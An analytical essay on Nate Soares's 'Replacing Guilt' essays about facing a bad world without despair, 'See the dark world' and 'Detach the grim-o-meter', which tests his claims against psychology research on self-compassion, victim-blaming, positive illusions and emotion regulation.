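# Nate Soares on facing a bad world without despair: "See the dark world" and "Detach the grim-o-meter"

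## The essays and the human limits they start from

*Replacing Guilt* is a series of essays on motivation by Nate Soares, an American researcher who works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He began publishing it on his blog, Minding Our Way, in April 2015. Soares thinks that many people drive themselves with guilt, and that they would work better and feel better if they drew on what they care about. Several of the essays discuss how a person who believes the world is in a very bad state can see that clearly without despairing. He advises people to accept the limits of a human mind, stop inventing reasons why bad things are tolerable, and set their mood by the work at hand rather than by the state of the world. The second piece of advice comes from "See the dark world" and the third from "Detach the grim-o-meter". Both rely on the first, which Soares develops earlier in the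 series.

Soares was working at Google when he attended his first workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies technical problems of long-term AI safety. He joined as a research fellow soon after. He became executive director on 1 June 2015, which he announced the day before in *Introductions* (2015), a post on MIRI's site. He confirmed the date in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, where he took questions from effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers). He is now MIRI's president. He told the same forum that his blog often touches on personal growth and "mindhacking", meaning deliberate work on one's own habits of thought.

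Soares had started the series six weeks before taking the job. Its opening post, *Replacing guilt* (2015), describes two kinds of reader. One watches television all day, feels terrible, and uses that feeling to get a burst of work done the next morning. The other feels guilty about stopping before the point of collapse and so is always worn out. Soares calls guilt "both unhealthy and inefficient" as a source of motivation and says it is common among effective altruists. He wants to replace it entirely with intrinsic drive, which is motivation that comes from wanting an outcome, not from duty or the fear of being a bad person.

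In the collected *Replacing Guilt* (2022) on the AI Alignment Forum, Soares arranges the essays in five parts after two preliminary pieces. The first, "Fighting for something", is for people with a listless guilt, a vague sense that there must be more to life, and argues against the nihilist view that nothing can matter. In the second, "Drop your obligations", Soares asks readers what they would put their effort into if there were nothing they felt they "should" do. The third, "Half monkey, half god", is the longest, with eleven essays, and contains most of his practical techniques for doing without guilt. The fourth, "The dark world", includes the two essays in this report's title, and in it Soares tries to turn what is wrong with the world into motivation. The last, "Fire within", describes states of mind in which guilt would seem foreign, including desperation, recklessness and defiance,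 which he calls dubious virtues.

### What a person "could have" done

Soares makes the case for human limits in part three, starting with the purpose of guilt. In *Don't steer with guilt*, he describes guilt as a tool "that works by not occurring". People attach guilt to the futures they want to avoid, and if it works as a deterrent, those futures never arrive and nobody feels guilty. When someone feels guilty every Sunday night, the deterrent is failing, and they feel bad every week without avoiding what they feel guilty about.

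"Not yet gods" is about why people keep feeling guilty. Soares writes that nobody feels guilty for failing to snap their fingers in just the way that would cure Alzheimer's disease. Yet many people feel guilty for failing to work until they drop every day, which he calls a psychological impossibility, or for failing to abandon a bad habit without any practice or retraining, which he calls a cognitive one. He thinks the difference is that people know they couldn't have cured Alzheimer's with a finger snap, but believe they could have stayed calm at a party, or closed a computer game at a reasonable hour and gone to bed.

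Soares accepts that people can, in some sense, do things they do not do, and he says his argument is not about free will. He thinks most people judge this "could" badly because they picture themselves standing above their own minds and picking which thoughts to have. But a brain makes choices through patterns formed by habit and circumstance. People who berate themselves for not choosing better treat the chooser as exempt from those patterns, as a god would be. Soares instead calls people "monkeys", meaning that their minds are fragile and only partly under their control.

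Because Soares thinks that acting as one wishes results from training and surroundings, his remedy for a lapse is to change the surroundings, practise, and try something else if that fails. He tells readers to help the monkey up when it stumbles, since it wants the same things they do.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the finger snap to the computer game. The comparison holds for working to collapse every day, which really is impossible, but the same person probably manages to go to bed at eleven on other nights. Since Soares does not claim that stopping was strictly impossible, his argument supports the more modest conclusion that, given the person's habits and where the computer stood, stopping was much less likely than it looks the next morning, and that making it likelier takes preparation the afternoon before. That is still worth knowing, but a person can now feel guilty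 for never having moved the computer.

### Compassion and excuses

Another worry is that people say "I could not have done otherwise" when they want to escape blame. The psychologist Juliana Breines had the same worry about self-compassion before she began to study it. In Scientific American's *The Self-Compassion Solution*, she asked, "does it let you off the hook too easily?"

In the essay "Self compassion", Soares asks the reader to recall a time of heavy guilt, then to imagine their own child, grown to the same age, in the same situation. Most people would want to protect and reassure the child, but many of them cannot feel that way towards themselves. To help them, he distinguishes compassion from pity and from making excuses, using the example of two recruits in a Second World War boot camp. The first is small and weak, tries as hard as anyone could, and fails to make the cut. The second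 wants to want to succeed, but is depressed, gets out of bed slightly too late each day, runs the course too slowly, and is sick with guilt. Soares says one can feel warmth for the second recruit "while making absolutely no excuses for their performance".

The example shows that the two attitudes can go together, since the standard stays where it was and neither recruit passes. But we need experiments to learn whether people who are told to go easy on themselves actually keep the standard.

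Psychologists define self-compassion much as Soares uses the word, as warmth towards oneself in difficulty and the recognition that making mistakes is part of being human. In *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation*, Breines and Chen (2012) ran four experiments to test whether it makes people complacent. In each, they randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group took a compassionate view of a failing. A second thought about their own good qualities, to separate compassion from self-praise. The third either wrote about a hobby or had no extra task.

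| Failing | Participants | Measure | Self-compassion | Self-esteem | Hobby or no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A personal weakness | 68 students | Belief that it can change (coders' rating, 0 to 2) | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| A recent wrong they still felt bad about | 91 students | Wish to make amends and not repeat it (1 to 7) | 4.97 | 4.11 | 4.36 |
| Poor score on a vocabulary test | 86 students | Seconds of study for a second test | 306.5 | 229.9 | 203.2 |
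| A personal weakness | 73 adults | Chose to meet someone who had overcome a similar one | 15 of 18 | 19 of 30 | 11 of 25 |

All four results are evidence against complacency. Mood does not explain the results in the three experiments that measured it, because the groups felt about equally good after the writing task. The first result is especially relevant to "Not yet gods", because Soares needs people to accept that they failed for reasons partly outside their control and still believe that they can change. In that experiment, people who treated a weakness kindly believed more strongly that it could change.

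Only the third experiment measured work. The students took a deliberately hard test of antonyms and averaged 4 out of 10. The self-compassion group then read a short message saying that many students found such tests difficult and that they should try not to be too hard on themselves. They studied about 50% longer for a second test than students who read no message. But study times varied much more in the self-compassion group (the standard deviation was 237 seconds, against 101 with no message), so a few persistent students may account for much of the gap. The difference in study time between the self-compassion and self-esteem groups was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between those conditions in the fourth experiment, which measured the choice of whom to meet. Despite the extra study, the self-compassion group scored only slightly higher on the second test (7.4 out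 of 10, against 6.9 and 7.0 in the other groups), a difference well within chance.

Later studies mostly found results in the same direction. Robinson-Auer (2024), writing in the *Cambridge Educational Research e-Journal*, cites a 2018 study by Moffitt and colleagues in which self-compassion again increased people's motivation to improve more than self-esteem did. Liao, Stead and Liao (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relation Between Self-Compassion and Self-Efficacy*, pooled 60 studies and found that self-compassionate people tend to be more confident that they can do what a task requires. The pooled results are correlations, and confidence could instead make people more self-compassionate, since it is easier to be kind to oneself when things are going well.

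There is less evidence about excuses specifically. Breines and Chen cite an earlier experiment by Leary and colleagues in which people led to feel self-compassion took more responsibility for their part in a bad event. Marshall and Fiocco (2024), in *The Effect of Compassion Meditation on Performance Attribution Following Task Failure*, gave 200 students either a self-compassion meditation or a control task and then made them fail at something. The two groups explained the failure in the same way, so the meditation did not lead people to make more excuses or to be more candid.

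It is also unclear how much reading an essay can help with any of this. In *Does Psychoeducation Help People to Respond to Goal Lapses With Self-Compassion?*, Biskas, Sirois and Webb (2023) had some of their 159 participants read four paragraphs on what self-compassion is and why it helps, while the others wrote about a daily routine. Everyone then described a recent lapse and wrote themselves a few kind and balanced sentences about it. Self-compassion rose in both groups, from 4.58 to 4.92 on a seven-point scale, and the reading made no detectable difference. If anything helped, it was probably writing these sentences, which gives some support to Soares's habit of setting exercises, like the one about the child, alongside his arguments. But even this is a guess, because everyone in the study did the writing. Cha, Serlachius and colleagues (2023) critically reviewed the field in *What Do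 (and Don’t) We Know About Self-Compassion?* because, despite growing research, a clear understanding of what self-compassion is, how it works and which outcomes it affects "remains elusive".

### The mortal realm, and three readers who stopped working

Part three ends with "Residing in the mortal realm", in which Soares combines the techniques into one procedure. The first step is to focus guilt by discarding whatever comes from other people's expectations or false obligations, and directing all the rest at the fact that the future is not yet the way the reader wants it to be. The second step is for readers to remember that they are mortal. Soares observes that people judge themselves as failed gods, a standard they would never apply to anyone else. To reside in the mortal realm is to judge oneself as a fallible human attempting something hard.

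The order of the steps matters. Once a person's only remaining guilt is about something they really want, they can let go of the guilt and, with luck, still want it.

On this view, a past failure leaves only information. The person learns how they tend to behave in certain conditions, and can then spend time and effort on fixing the fault or accept it and plan around it. Soares adds that willpower alone is rarely enough to fix it. The failure is not evidence about what he calls "the color of your soul". The same applies to someone who feels guilty about never having moved the computer, since that too is something they have learned about themselves, and they can move it tonight. The rule fits private failings better than wrongs against other people. Someone who has badly hurt a friend owes the friend something, and "information about what to do next" doesn't adequately describe that obligation,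 even if what to do next is to apologise.

Soares then reports that, over the previous few months, three people had told him he had broken their motivation systems. One had become less able to care about their work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and the third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. He says this was partly intended, because he thinks guilt does harm in the long run. But he had meant to replace guilt with another motive, and these readers had not gained one.

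We can't tell how common the problem is from three people who happened to get in touch, but their complaints are informative, and they differ. The third reader had done what the essays recommend. The first reader's case is harder to explain, because Soares expects people to keep caring about the work when their guilt goes. Either that reader's caring had depended on guilt, or they had mistaken guilt for caring.

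The experiments on self-compassion do not settle this, because they start with people who already feel bad. Breines and Chen asked participants to recall a wrong they still felt guilty about, and they doubt that self-compassion would be relevant or helpful to someone who feels no guilt. Soares wants the guilt gone altogether. Baker and McNulty's *Self-compassion and relationship maintenance* (2011) is closer to the case of the three readers. It combines two correlational studies, an experiment and a longitudinal study of how people respond to their mistakes with a romantic partner. Self-compassion went with more motivation to correct mistakes among conscientious men, and with less among men low in conscientiousness. Among women it was never harmful, whatever their conscientiousness. Baker and McNulty interpret this to mean that the effect of self-compassion depends on whether a person has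 some other reason to correct their mistakes. Their suggestion that women generally have one for cultural or biological reasons is speculative, and romantic relationships are a narrow setting. But the general idea that the effect of removing self-criticism depends on a person's other motives fits what Soares heard.

Biskas and colleagues describe a related finding that people low in self-compassion are more likely to imagine a self-compassionate version of themselves as lazy and irresponsible. Some of them may be right about themselves, though the usual interpretation is that they are mistaken.

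Soares looked for a reason to act other than guilt. He promised readers "a different way of looking at the world", from which guilt would seem quaint and something else would guide action, "maybe cold resolve, maybe hot desire". He did not give them a new goal, because he had just told them to drop every "supposed to" and a goal from him would be another. In the essays on the dark world, he tries to describe this way of looking. He turns from readers' own failings to what is wrong with everything else, and asks them to look at it without explaining any of it away.

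## Refusing to explain away what is wrong with the world

"See the dark world" opens with three characters who each find a reason to tolerate something unpleasant. Carol has convinced herself that she needn't worry about people suffering far away, because she helps her own community and gives to her church, and nobody can expect more of her. Dave failed a job interview and tells his friends that the interviewers were biased and asked stupid questions. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. None of them thinks the situation is good, and Carol would readily agree that it is terrible for children to suffer abroad. Soares calls the reflex to find such reasons "tolerification". It happens whenever someone notices something bad and feels an urge to explain it, especially if the explanation takes away pressure they would otherwise feel.

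Soares thinks that people often use blame and cynicism to explain away what is wrong with the world. People readily admit that the world is broken, then blame a group they hate. Cynics treat cruelty and neglect as natural, and so as nothing to be troubled by. A person can therefore talk gloomily about the world without seeing what Soares calls the dark world, an unacceptable world with no explanation that makes it feel acceptable.

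In the next essay, "Choose without suffering", he suggests why people do this. They get frustrated when none of their options seems acceptable, so they adjust their explanation of the situation until one does, and they can act only then. If that is right, tolerification helps people act, and anyone who gives it up has to learn to choose between bad and worse without it.

Soares defines tolerification by the relief it brings, so a tolerifying explanation can still be true. Dave's interviewers may have been biased, and plenty of moral philosophers agree with Carol that people owe more to those near them. In "Transmute guilt into resolve", Soares concedes that someone who walks past a beggar may be correct that their effort would do more good elsewhere, but says that telling themselves this is also a coping mechanism. So people who catch themselves tolerifying have a reason to recheck the explanation,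 but not yet a reason to drop it.

### Blaming the person who suffers

In the same essay, Soares describes a friend who cared about his own friends and about humanity in the abstract, but found most people too shallow and spiteful to be worth the effort. The friend had taught sixth grade, so Soares asked whether those people had been worth the effort when they were eleven. The friend said yes. Soares then asked how he felt about whatever had changed them. The friend reported some anger, a feeling of helplessness, and some victim-blaming that he didn't endorse. Soares took the last two for defences, since someone who truly didn't care about these people wouldn't need to tell himself it was their fault.

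Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, tested a similar idea. They proposed that people need to believe in a just world, where everyone gets what they deserve, because otherwise effort would seem pointless. Someone who watches an innocent person suffer and can't stop it can protect that belief by deciding the victim is not a very good person.

Lerner and Simmons analysed the responses of 72 female students, who thought they were studying how people show emotion. On a television monitor, the students watched another young woman try to memorise pairs of nonsense syllables and appear to receive painful electric shocks for her mistakes. She was working with the experimenters and received no shocks. After ten minutes, the students rated her on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable. The researchers subtracted each student's earlier rating of herself, so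 a negative score means that the student rated the victim below herself. In their previous research, people had usually rated others slightly above themselves.

| What the observers believed | Observers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Their group had voted to pay her for right answers instead of shocking her | 14 | −5.07 |
| The tape was old, and she was now fine | 10 | −11.10 |
| The experiment was over | 14 | −12.85 |
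| They had voted on what would happen to her next, but did not know the result | 11 | −25.18 |
| She would now receive more shocks | 14 | −25.78 |
| She had reluctantly agreed to the shocks so that they could get course credit | 9 | −34.00 |

Observers who expected the victim to receive more shocks rated her about 20 points lower than those who knew they had rescued her. Observers were harshest when she was suffering for their sake. The groups were small, though, and the two groups who thought her suffering was over did not differ reliably on this measure from either the rescuers or those who expected more shocks.

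Nearly all the observers who did not yet know the result of the vote had chosen to reward the victim, but they still rated her as low as the observers who could do nothing did. People who work on problems that they may never see solved are in a similar position, so deciding to help may not be enough to quiet the urge to explain the problem away. The students also wrote comments on the experiment before they learned that the shocks were fake. Those who criticised it gave the victim an average score of −5.16, against −24.35 from those who wrote something positive. Soares would expect this, because people who accept that a situation is wrong have less need to find fault with its victim. But the students chose what to write, and perhaps the kinder ones both disliked the experiment and liked the victim. Lerner and Simmons did not know why some observers rejected the experiment and others the victim.

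Soares also assumes that explaining something away weakens the will to act on it, but another shock experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *Justification and compensation*, 136 female students could compensate the victim either before or after they rated her personality. Those who had watched her suffer compensated her more than a control group did, even if they had already disparaged her in their ratings. However, the experimenters gave the students a direct opportunity to help, which Carol does not have.

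### The price and the value of a life

The most detailed case in "See the dark world" concerns Alice and Bob, two characters from *The value of a life*, an allegory that Soares published in February 2015, two months before the series began. In the allegory, a civilisation mines gold to save its people from a dragon. Some citizens write books instead, but only when a book saves more lives, by raising the miners' morale and productivity, than its author could save in the mines. Because everyone aims to save as many people as possible, one can calculate exactly what it costs to save one more, which is about the price of a thousand movie tickets.

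In the later essay, Soares puts the price of a life at about $3,000. Both characters find this uncomfortable. Bob protests that lives are sacred and that nobody can make decisions by attaching dollar values to them. Alice accepts the figure and points out that people who act as if a life were worth more will save fewer lives than they could. She concludes that a life must be worth little more than its price, or a few thousand soft drinks. Saving lives then seems less urgent to her.

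Alice and Bob are each half right. Suppose someone has $30,000 to give, and one charity can save a life for $3,000 and another for $10,000. The first would save ten people and the second three. Bob refuses to compare lives with money, so he has no way to choose between the charities and could save seven fewer people as a result. Alice would choose correctly, but the price is not a measure of what a life is worth. Saving a life is cheap because nobody has yet paid for all the cheap ways of doing it. Parents who could save their own child for $3,000 would not conclude that the child is worth $3,000.

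So a life can be almost priceless and also cost $3,000 to save. If both are true, many ordinary purchases cost as much as saving somebody's life, which is hard to accept. Bob avoids the thought by denying that a life costs so little to save, and Alice by denying that it is worth so much. Soares wants readers to look at the gap between a life's value and the cost of saving it. He does not tell them to give their money away, which would be odd after a whole part of the series on dropping obligations. He asks them to imagine that they need a new car to keep their job and could just about spare a few thousand dollars, while other people are dying in extreme poverty. Then he asks what they would do, and offers no answer.

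### Asking "what if"

Soares uses questions like this to stop tolerifying. The person notices the urge to explain, supposes that the thing they fear is true, and plans what they would do in that case. They don't have to believe the supposition, which makes it easier to think about, and Soares finds that having a plan often makes it easier to admit the truth.

Dave could use the method after his interview. When he catches himself listing the interviewers' faults, he asks, "What if I failed because I wasn't skilled enough?" He might then practise more or switch careers. If he needs a job immediately, he might apply for many jobs while still underqualified, knowing that most employers will turn him down. If he doesn't ask the question, he is likely to go into the next interview with the same skills and an excuse ready for when he fails. Even if the interviewers were biased, he loses very little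 by asking, since more practice would probably help anyway.

The method is less reliable on larger questions. Soares asks what readers would do if unwanted pregnancies could ruin the lives of mother and child, and unborn children also had a right to life. This resembles the case of Alice and Bob, because either side of the abortion debate could escape the conflict by denying half of it. But people who reject one half after thinking hard about abortion are not necessarily avoiding the conflict, and they may be right. Soares says he isn't claiming his suppositions are accurate, and that he wants readers to imagine the world "as bad as it might be". This helps them consider an unwelcome possibility, but they still have to find out whether it is real. If they practise only on bleak possibilities, they may start to treat bleakness as a sign of truth.

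### Whether people need comforting beliefs

Soares often hears people say they have to believe something false because they couldn't go on otherwise. He replies that admitting the world is unacceptable will not kill anyone, because "the world is already as unacceptable as it is". This doesn't quite answer them, because admitting the facts gives a person a painful belief they did not have before, even though the facts stay the same. Soares agrees that the truth will probably be hard to bear and will change people, but he thinks it need not break them and can make them stronger, which psychologists could test.

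Many psychologists once believed that a healthy mind sees reality accurately. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, reviewed research that seemed to contradict this. They argued that most people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events, and are unrealistically optimistic. For example, most people rate themselves above average on a wide range of good qualities and feel they have more control over dice they throw themselves. Moderately depressed people tend to have a more balanced view of themselves. Taylor and Brown concluded that these illusions appear to help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

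The psychologists Colvin and Block disputed the evidence. Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* that their critics had concentrated on three pages about how common the illusions are, and that the evidence of the illusions' benefits came in the next section.

A much larger review, *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018), supports a modest version of the claim. It combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 people and found that those with inflated views of themselves reported greater well-being and less depression. The correlation was weak (0.18), accounting for about 3% of the differences between people. It was similar (0.16) among people in adverse circumstances, such as illness. In the ten studies that followed people over time, those with inflated views also tended to be better off later, even after the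 researchers allowed for how they had felt at the start.

People who flatter themselves may also exaggerate how happy they are. Replication Index's *Self-Enhancement*, a critical review of this research, gives little weight to self-ratings and cites a study by Taylor in which positive illusions did not correlate significantly with peers' ratings of mental health. Dufner and colleagues checked for this problem and found a smaller but still positive correlation (0.12) when other people rated the person's well-being. In the six sounder studies that used mental health experts, the correlation was 0.25. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, still described the findings as "mixed and even contradictory".

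All this research is about people's illusions about themselves. It applies directly to Dave, who blames the interviewers to protect his opinion of himself, but much less to Carol or Alice, whose explanations are about what they owe to strangers or what a life is worth. Dufner and colleagues also measured how people felt, and Dave could feel better after blaming the interviewers but still be out of work. Soares recommends facing the truth because it gives people drive and shows them what needs doing. The research suggests that it may also make them slightly less content.

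### Resolve and despair

Soares tells readers to let the urge to explain build up without giving in to it, and to see whether they feel a growing desire to change the world. He says he finds "a deep well of intrinsic drive" there. He knows others may feel only despair, and tries to prepare them in "Being unable to despair", the essay that opens this part of the series.

Soares observes that people who despair over one problem often get to work on another, so despair is not a fixed trait. He then argues that people cannot opt out of a bad situation by doing nothing. Staying in bed and ignoring email is an action with its own merits and drawbacks, and sometimes it is exactly what a person needs to recover. He also reminds readers that they are only human and may feel small and scared for a while without being unfit for the task. The title is stronger than the advice, because Soares expects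 people to feel helpless sometimes and asks them to carry on anyway.

In "Transmute guilt into resolve", Soares describes how people avoid the pain of seeing a beggar. Some pretend not to notice, while some apologise, hand over some change or blame the party they voted against. Others feel guilty, which he counts as another escape because guilt can be easier to bear than the pain. He does think guilt is a healthy reminder for people who want to help others but are doing nothing about it. People who are already doing what they can have nothing to correct, so he suggests that they feel the pain and take it as a reason to push themselves "as hard as is healthy and sustainable but no harder".

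They will usually still walk past the beggar. Soares wants them to remember that they do so because too many other things need doing first, not because the beggar isn't worth helping. He calls a very similar thought, that one's effort would do more good elsewhere, a coping mechanism. The difference seems to be whether people use the thought to stop the pain or believe it and still feel the pain.

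"Dark, not colorless", the last essay in this part, is about friends of Soares who tried to see the dark world and despaired. They went from thinking they were too small to fix it to thinking that nothing mattered. Soares replies that a cold, empty universe would probably not make anyone despair, because nothing in it could have gone better. People despair over ours because so much is wrong that could be right, so he takes their hopelessness as a sign that there is something worth saving. Some 150,000 people die every day, he writes, while children laugh, lovers meet and somebody understands a deep fact about the universe for the first time.

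In *Guises of Despair*, the philosopher Béatrice Han-Pile (2025) restates her earlier, similar view that people despair when they can't stop wanting something of great value and are convinced they cannot have it. This supports Soares's claim that despair depends on caring about something. But his reminder does nothing about the conviction that the thing is out of reach, and dwelling on its value might make that conviction hurt more. Soares does say that a dark world is not a lost one, but whether that is true of a particular problem depends on the facts.

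*On Hope and Despair (Part II)* (2024), a Cardiff University philosophy blog post, distinguishes between hoping for an outcome and being hopeful about it. A person can keep hoping for something they don't expect to happen. Someone who thinks the odds are very poor might do better with this distinction. Hoping without expecting success fits Soares's advice better than optimism does, because it doesn't require overestimating the odds.

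### Who should follow the advice

Soares says that tolerification is toxic to motivation "in me", and that his kind of drive is more reliable than guilt "for me, at least". He has little evidence about anyone else. He suggests that readers experiment with not explaining a bad thing away and see what they feel. That is reasonable when little is at stake, as after a failed interview, but it could harm someone close to depression. Partway through "See the dark world", Soares warns that he is assuming a resilient reader, and that anyone who could be harmed by acknowledging adversity should consider skipping the rest. In "Being unable to despair" he adds that for every person who needs a piece of advice, someone else needs the opposite.

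Readers have to decide which kind of person they are, which is difficult if, as Soares says, the same person despairs over one problem and works hard on another. Trying the method on something small first would be sensible. At least one reader found the essay very useful, though nobody seems to have counted how many it made miserable. *An unofficial Replacing Guilt tier list* ranks the posts in the series by how helpful or insightful its author found them, and puts "See the dark world" in the top group.

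The idea has also attracted satire. *The 8 techniques to tolerify the dark world*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, recommends positive thinking, sarcasm, consuming endless books and films, and being permanently tired or busy. It also suggests thinking about a problem forever, raging alongside friends who face discrimination before returning to a life without any, and, lastly, writing against tolerification. That last joke could apply to Soares and his admirers, since feeling honest about the world can relieve the pressure to act just as an excuse can.

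One reader objected that the post would probably do more harm than good, because it made people feel bad about the ways they cope without helping them to do anything else. Soares welcomed the criticism and explained that the post was an outlet for frustration with his own coping mechanisms. He added that its value perhaps lay in writing it and not in anyone else reading it.

The objection is less damaging to Soares, because he gives people something to do next and lets them hide in bed for a while. But he also tells readers to see "everything intolerable", and most of them can do nothing about most of it. A comforting explanation of a distant war does little harm if the person who believes it could not have affected the war anyway. Such explanations do more harm in failed relationships, which Soares has watched drag on for months because the truth was too frightening to consider.

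## Setting mood by the task at hand, not by the state of the world

Soares wrote "Detach the grim-o-meter" because he suspected that his first essays on the dark world had led readers to picture him going around with his jaw set all day, and he wanted to correct them. The grim-o-meter is his name for a person's inner setting for how grim to feel and act. He thinks many people dutifully adjust it to match how bad things are. When they hear that they may fail a class, they become a little grimmer and work harder. When they hear about an earthquake in Nepal, they become a little grimmer again, and perhaps feel guilty if the grimness fades too soon.

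Soares thinks people who set their mood by the state of the world are behaving like characters in a story. In a film about a kidnapped child, the detective grows grimmer each time the danger to the child increases, and can relax only after the rescue. The detective has a single case that will end, but people who take the same attitude to the whole world have no such ending to wait for. Even so, Soares has met many who believe they are obliged to get grimmer the more trouble they see.

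### Why the world doesn't fit on the meter

Soares guesses that a grim-o-meter has about seven settings, or twelve on a good day. If people set it by the absolute state of the world, it will stay at the maximum at least until humanity is out of danger. If they spread the settings over the ups and downs of a normal lifetime, their mood will swing with events that barely affect their daily lives, such as an economic shock in China. He thinks neither approach sounds fun or useful.

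Soares does no arithmetic here, but a rough calculation helps show the problem of scale. If 8 billion lives are spread evenly over twelve settings, each setting covers about 667 million. The Nepal earthquake of April 2015, which killed about 9,000 people, would move the meter by roughly a seventy-thousandth of a setting, too little for anyone to feel. On a logarithmic meter where one death is 0 and everyone's death is 12, each setting stands for nearly seven times as many deaths as the one below it, and the earthquake comes out near 5. But the 150,000 people who die every day would already hold that meter above 6, so the earthquake would raise it by only about three hundredths of a setting.

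One could improve the meter again by counting only deaths above the usual number. It would then read almost 5 for the earthquake and 0 on an ordinary day. That deals with the objection about scale, but it doesn't explain why an accountant in Ohio should spend the day at setting 5.

Soares's other objection is that grimness helps people buckle down, so it should rise as the work in front of them gets harder and fall when they have a chance to rest. Suppose the accountant and a nurse in Kathmandu both know how many people the earthquake killed. On this view, the nurse has good reason to be grim during her shift, and less reason once she gets home and needs to recover. The accountant has good reason to be grim at the end of the tax year, when his own work gets harder.

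Soares gives no evidence for this purpose, and it is probably too narrow. People also use mood to show each other that they have understood a loss. If the accountant's colleague has lost relatives in Nepal, he should be solemn around her even if that doesn't help him work. The rule still holds if "local" includes the people nearby as well as the work.

### Belief, resolve and mood

Soares asks readers to face everything intolerable and also tells them they can go on a picnic. The two pieces of advice are consistent if assessment, resolve and mood are separate. Assessment is what people believe about how bad a situation is and how much is at stake, resolve is their steady determination to do something about it, and mood is the setting on the grim-o-meter. In the earlier essays, Soares asks people to keep their assessment honest and draw resolve from it. Here he says that neither requires them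 to feel grim all the time.

Someone can therefore look at the bad things in the world, feel "cold resolve", and then have a pleasant afternoon outdoors. Soares admits this would be a little weird. He recommends a mix of playfulness, curiosity, relaxation, calm and grim determination. He also suggests dark humour, since "everybody's dying, after all".

People who tolerify feel better by changing what they believe, as Alice did when she decided that a life is worth little more than it costs to save. Someone who detaches the grim-o-meter feels better while still believing that a life is worth far more than that. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, because thinking "my mood isn't supposed to track the war" also relieves pressure. To check that only their mood has changed, people could ask themselves whether they still think the war is as bad as they did before, and whether they are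 still doing what they had decided to do about it.

Soares doesn't always distinguish the terms. In "Choose without suffering" he praises "a grim resolve" to do one's best in a bad situation. He also wants people who pass a beggar to feel the pain of it. This is consistent with the picnic only if the pain comes when they look at the problem and doesn't have to last all day.

### Bad options and bad news

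"Choose without suffering" begins with Eve, whose manager tells her to get up at five the next morning to staff an event a few hours' drive away, or lose her job. She will probably complain all evening and try to convince herself either that it won't be so bad or that her manager is a terrible person. Soares sees some use in her frustration, because it may make her search harder for another way out or prompt other people to help. He tells readers to look for a third option first, and then ask for help. If neither works, Eve should compare her two options with each other instead of with what she thinks should have happened.

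Soares imagines a world in which a million people will die of preventable diseases whatever he does. He can improve three people's lives, try to change politics, or fund research. It seems obvious to him that he should do whatever saves the most lives. The million deaths happen under every option, so they cannot affect which is best. They may still matter when people decide how much time or money to give to the problem. After that, people don't need to feel terrible about those deaths to choose well.

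In "Simply locate yourself", Soares considers the moment when bad news arrives. He asks the reader to imagine a bet on a ten-sided die, with a 90% chance of winning $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $10,000. The reader accepts because the average gain is $899,000, but loses. They may feel sick or angry, or try to deny what they have just seen.

In a second version, the reader goes to sleep and wakes as ten identical copies on ten planets. Nine copies wake in blue rooms, each $1 million richer, and one wakes in a red room, $10,000 poorer. The copy who sees red walls may simply think, "I'm the me in the red room". Soares considers the two bets more or less the same and recommends always reacting as this copy does. People can then treat bad news as information about where they are, rather than as a sign that the universe has been unfair to them. He suggests they imagine having just arrived,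 look around, and ask what to do next.

But the copy in the red room has a consolation that an ordinary loser lacks, because nine people with the same memories really are rich. Soares relies on this when he retells the bet with branching universes, where the loser calls the $10,000 the price of the other branches' winnings. Unless such branches exist, someone who loses an ordinary bet has paid without any other version of them winning.

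Much of the comfort comes from the winners. If the bet were reversed, so that nine copies lost and one won, a copy in a red room would have much less to be pleased about. They could still recognise that the past is fixed and that they have to start from where they are, but so could someone with no copies. One reader compared this to chess, where the best move depends only on the current state of the board. This is good advice about what to do next, and it may take away the feeling of unfairness. It offers less comfort when the loss is someone else's. People can learn something about where they live from an earthquake, but the thousands it killed had not accepted a bet.

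### Whether people can detach

One person on LessWrong asked for help with the essay, which they took to imply that people can detach the grim-o-meter at will once they notice it is attached to the whole world. They were finding this hard. The complaint is fair, because Soares gives many reasons for detaching and almost no method.

One reply recommended much the same remedies as for procrastination. The person should choose something to do other than feel sad, start it as soon as they have free time, and perhaps put a to-do list on the wall. The writer told them to check whether part of them believed that feeling bad about a problem helps to solve it. The writer argued, without offering evidence, that people feel bad partly to show that they care. Another reply suggested starting to work on improving the world and taking some consolation in doing all one can.

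An experiment in *A glimmer of hope* (Zeier, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives each reply some support. Participants read about the decline of bumblebees and then worked on a task for a fixed time. One group's work earned donations for an environmental organisation, while the other's achieved nothing. Fear and guilt fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the useless task, or just the passing of time, reduced them about as much as the useful task did. But hope rose more in the group whose work earned donations.

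People can also detach to some extent when asked. In an experiment reported in *Social good reappraisal as a novel and effective emotion regulation strategy*, 104 people rated their negative feelings at 5.89 when they just looked at unpleasant images and 3.65 when they tried to distance themselves. They rated neutral images at 1.25, so distancing removed about half of the negative feeling that the unpleasant images added.

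Distancing is harder with events in people's own lives. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, a study of everyday bad events, distancing did not reliably improve people's mood, but looking for something good in the event did. People who tried this scored 24.92 for negative mood, compared with 30.91 for those who only reflected. Soares might be wary of this method, since people who look for a bright side can easily end up tolerifying.

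Soares's advice to adopt "whatever demeanor you need" probably won't help if readers take it to mean looking cheerful. Hennemann, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *How to Deal With Negative Climate Emotions?*, showed 274 people images of events such as floods and wildfires. On a nine-point scale, participants' feelings improved by 0.70 when they reinterpreted an image and by 0.42 when they just kept looking at it, but by only 0.29 when they hid their emotions.

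### Whether calmer people do less

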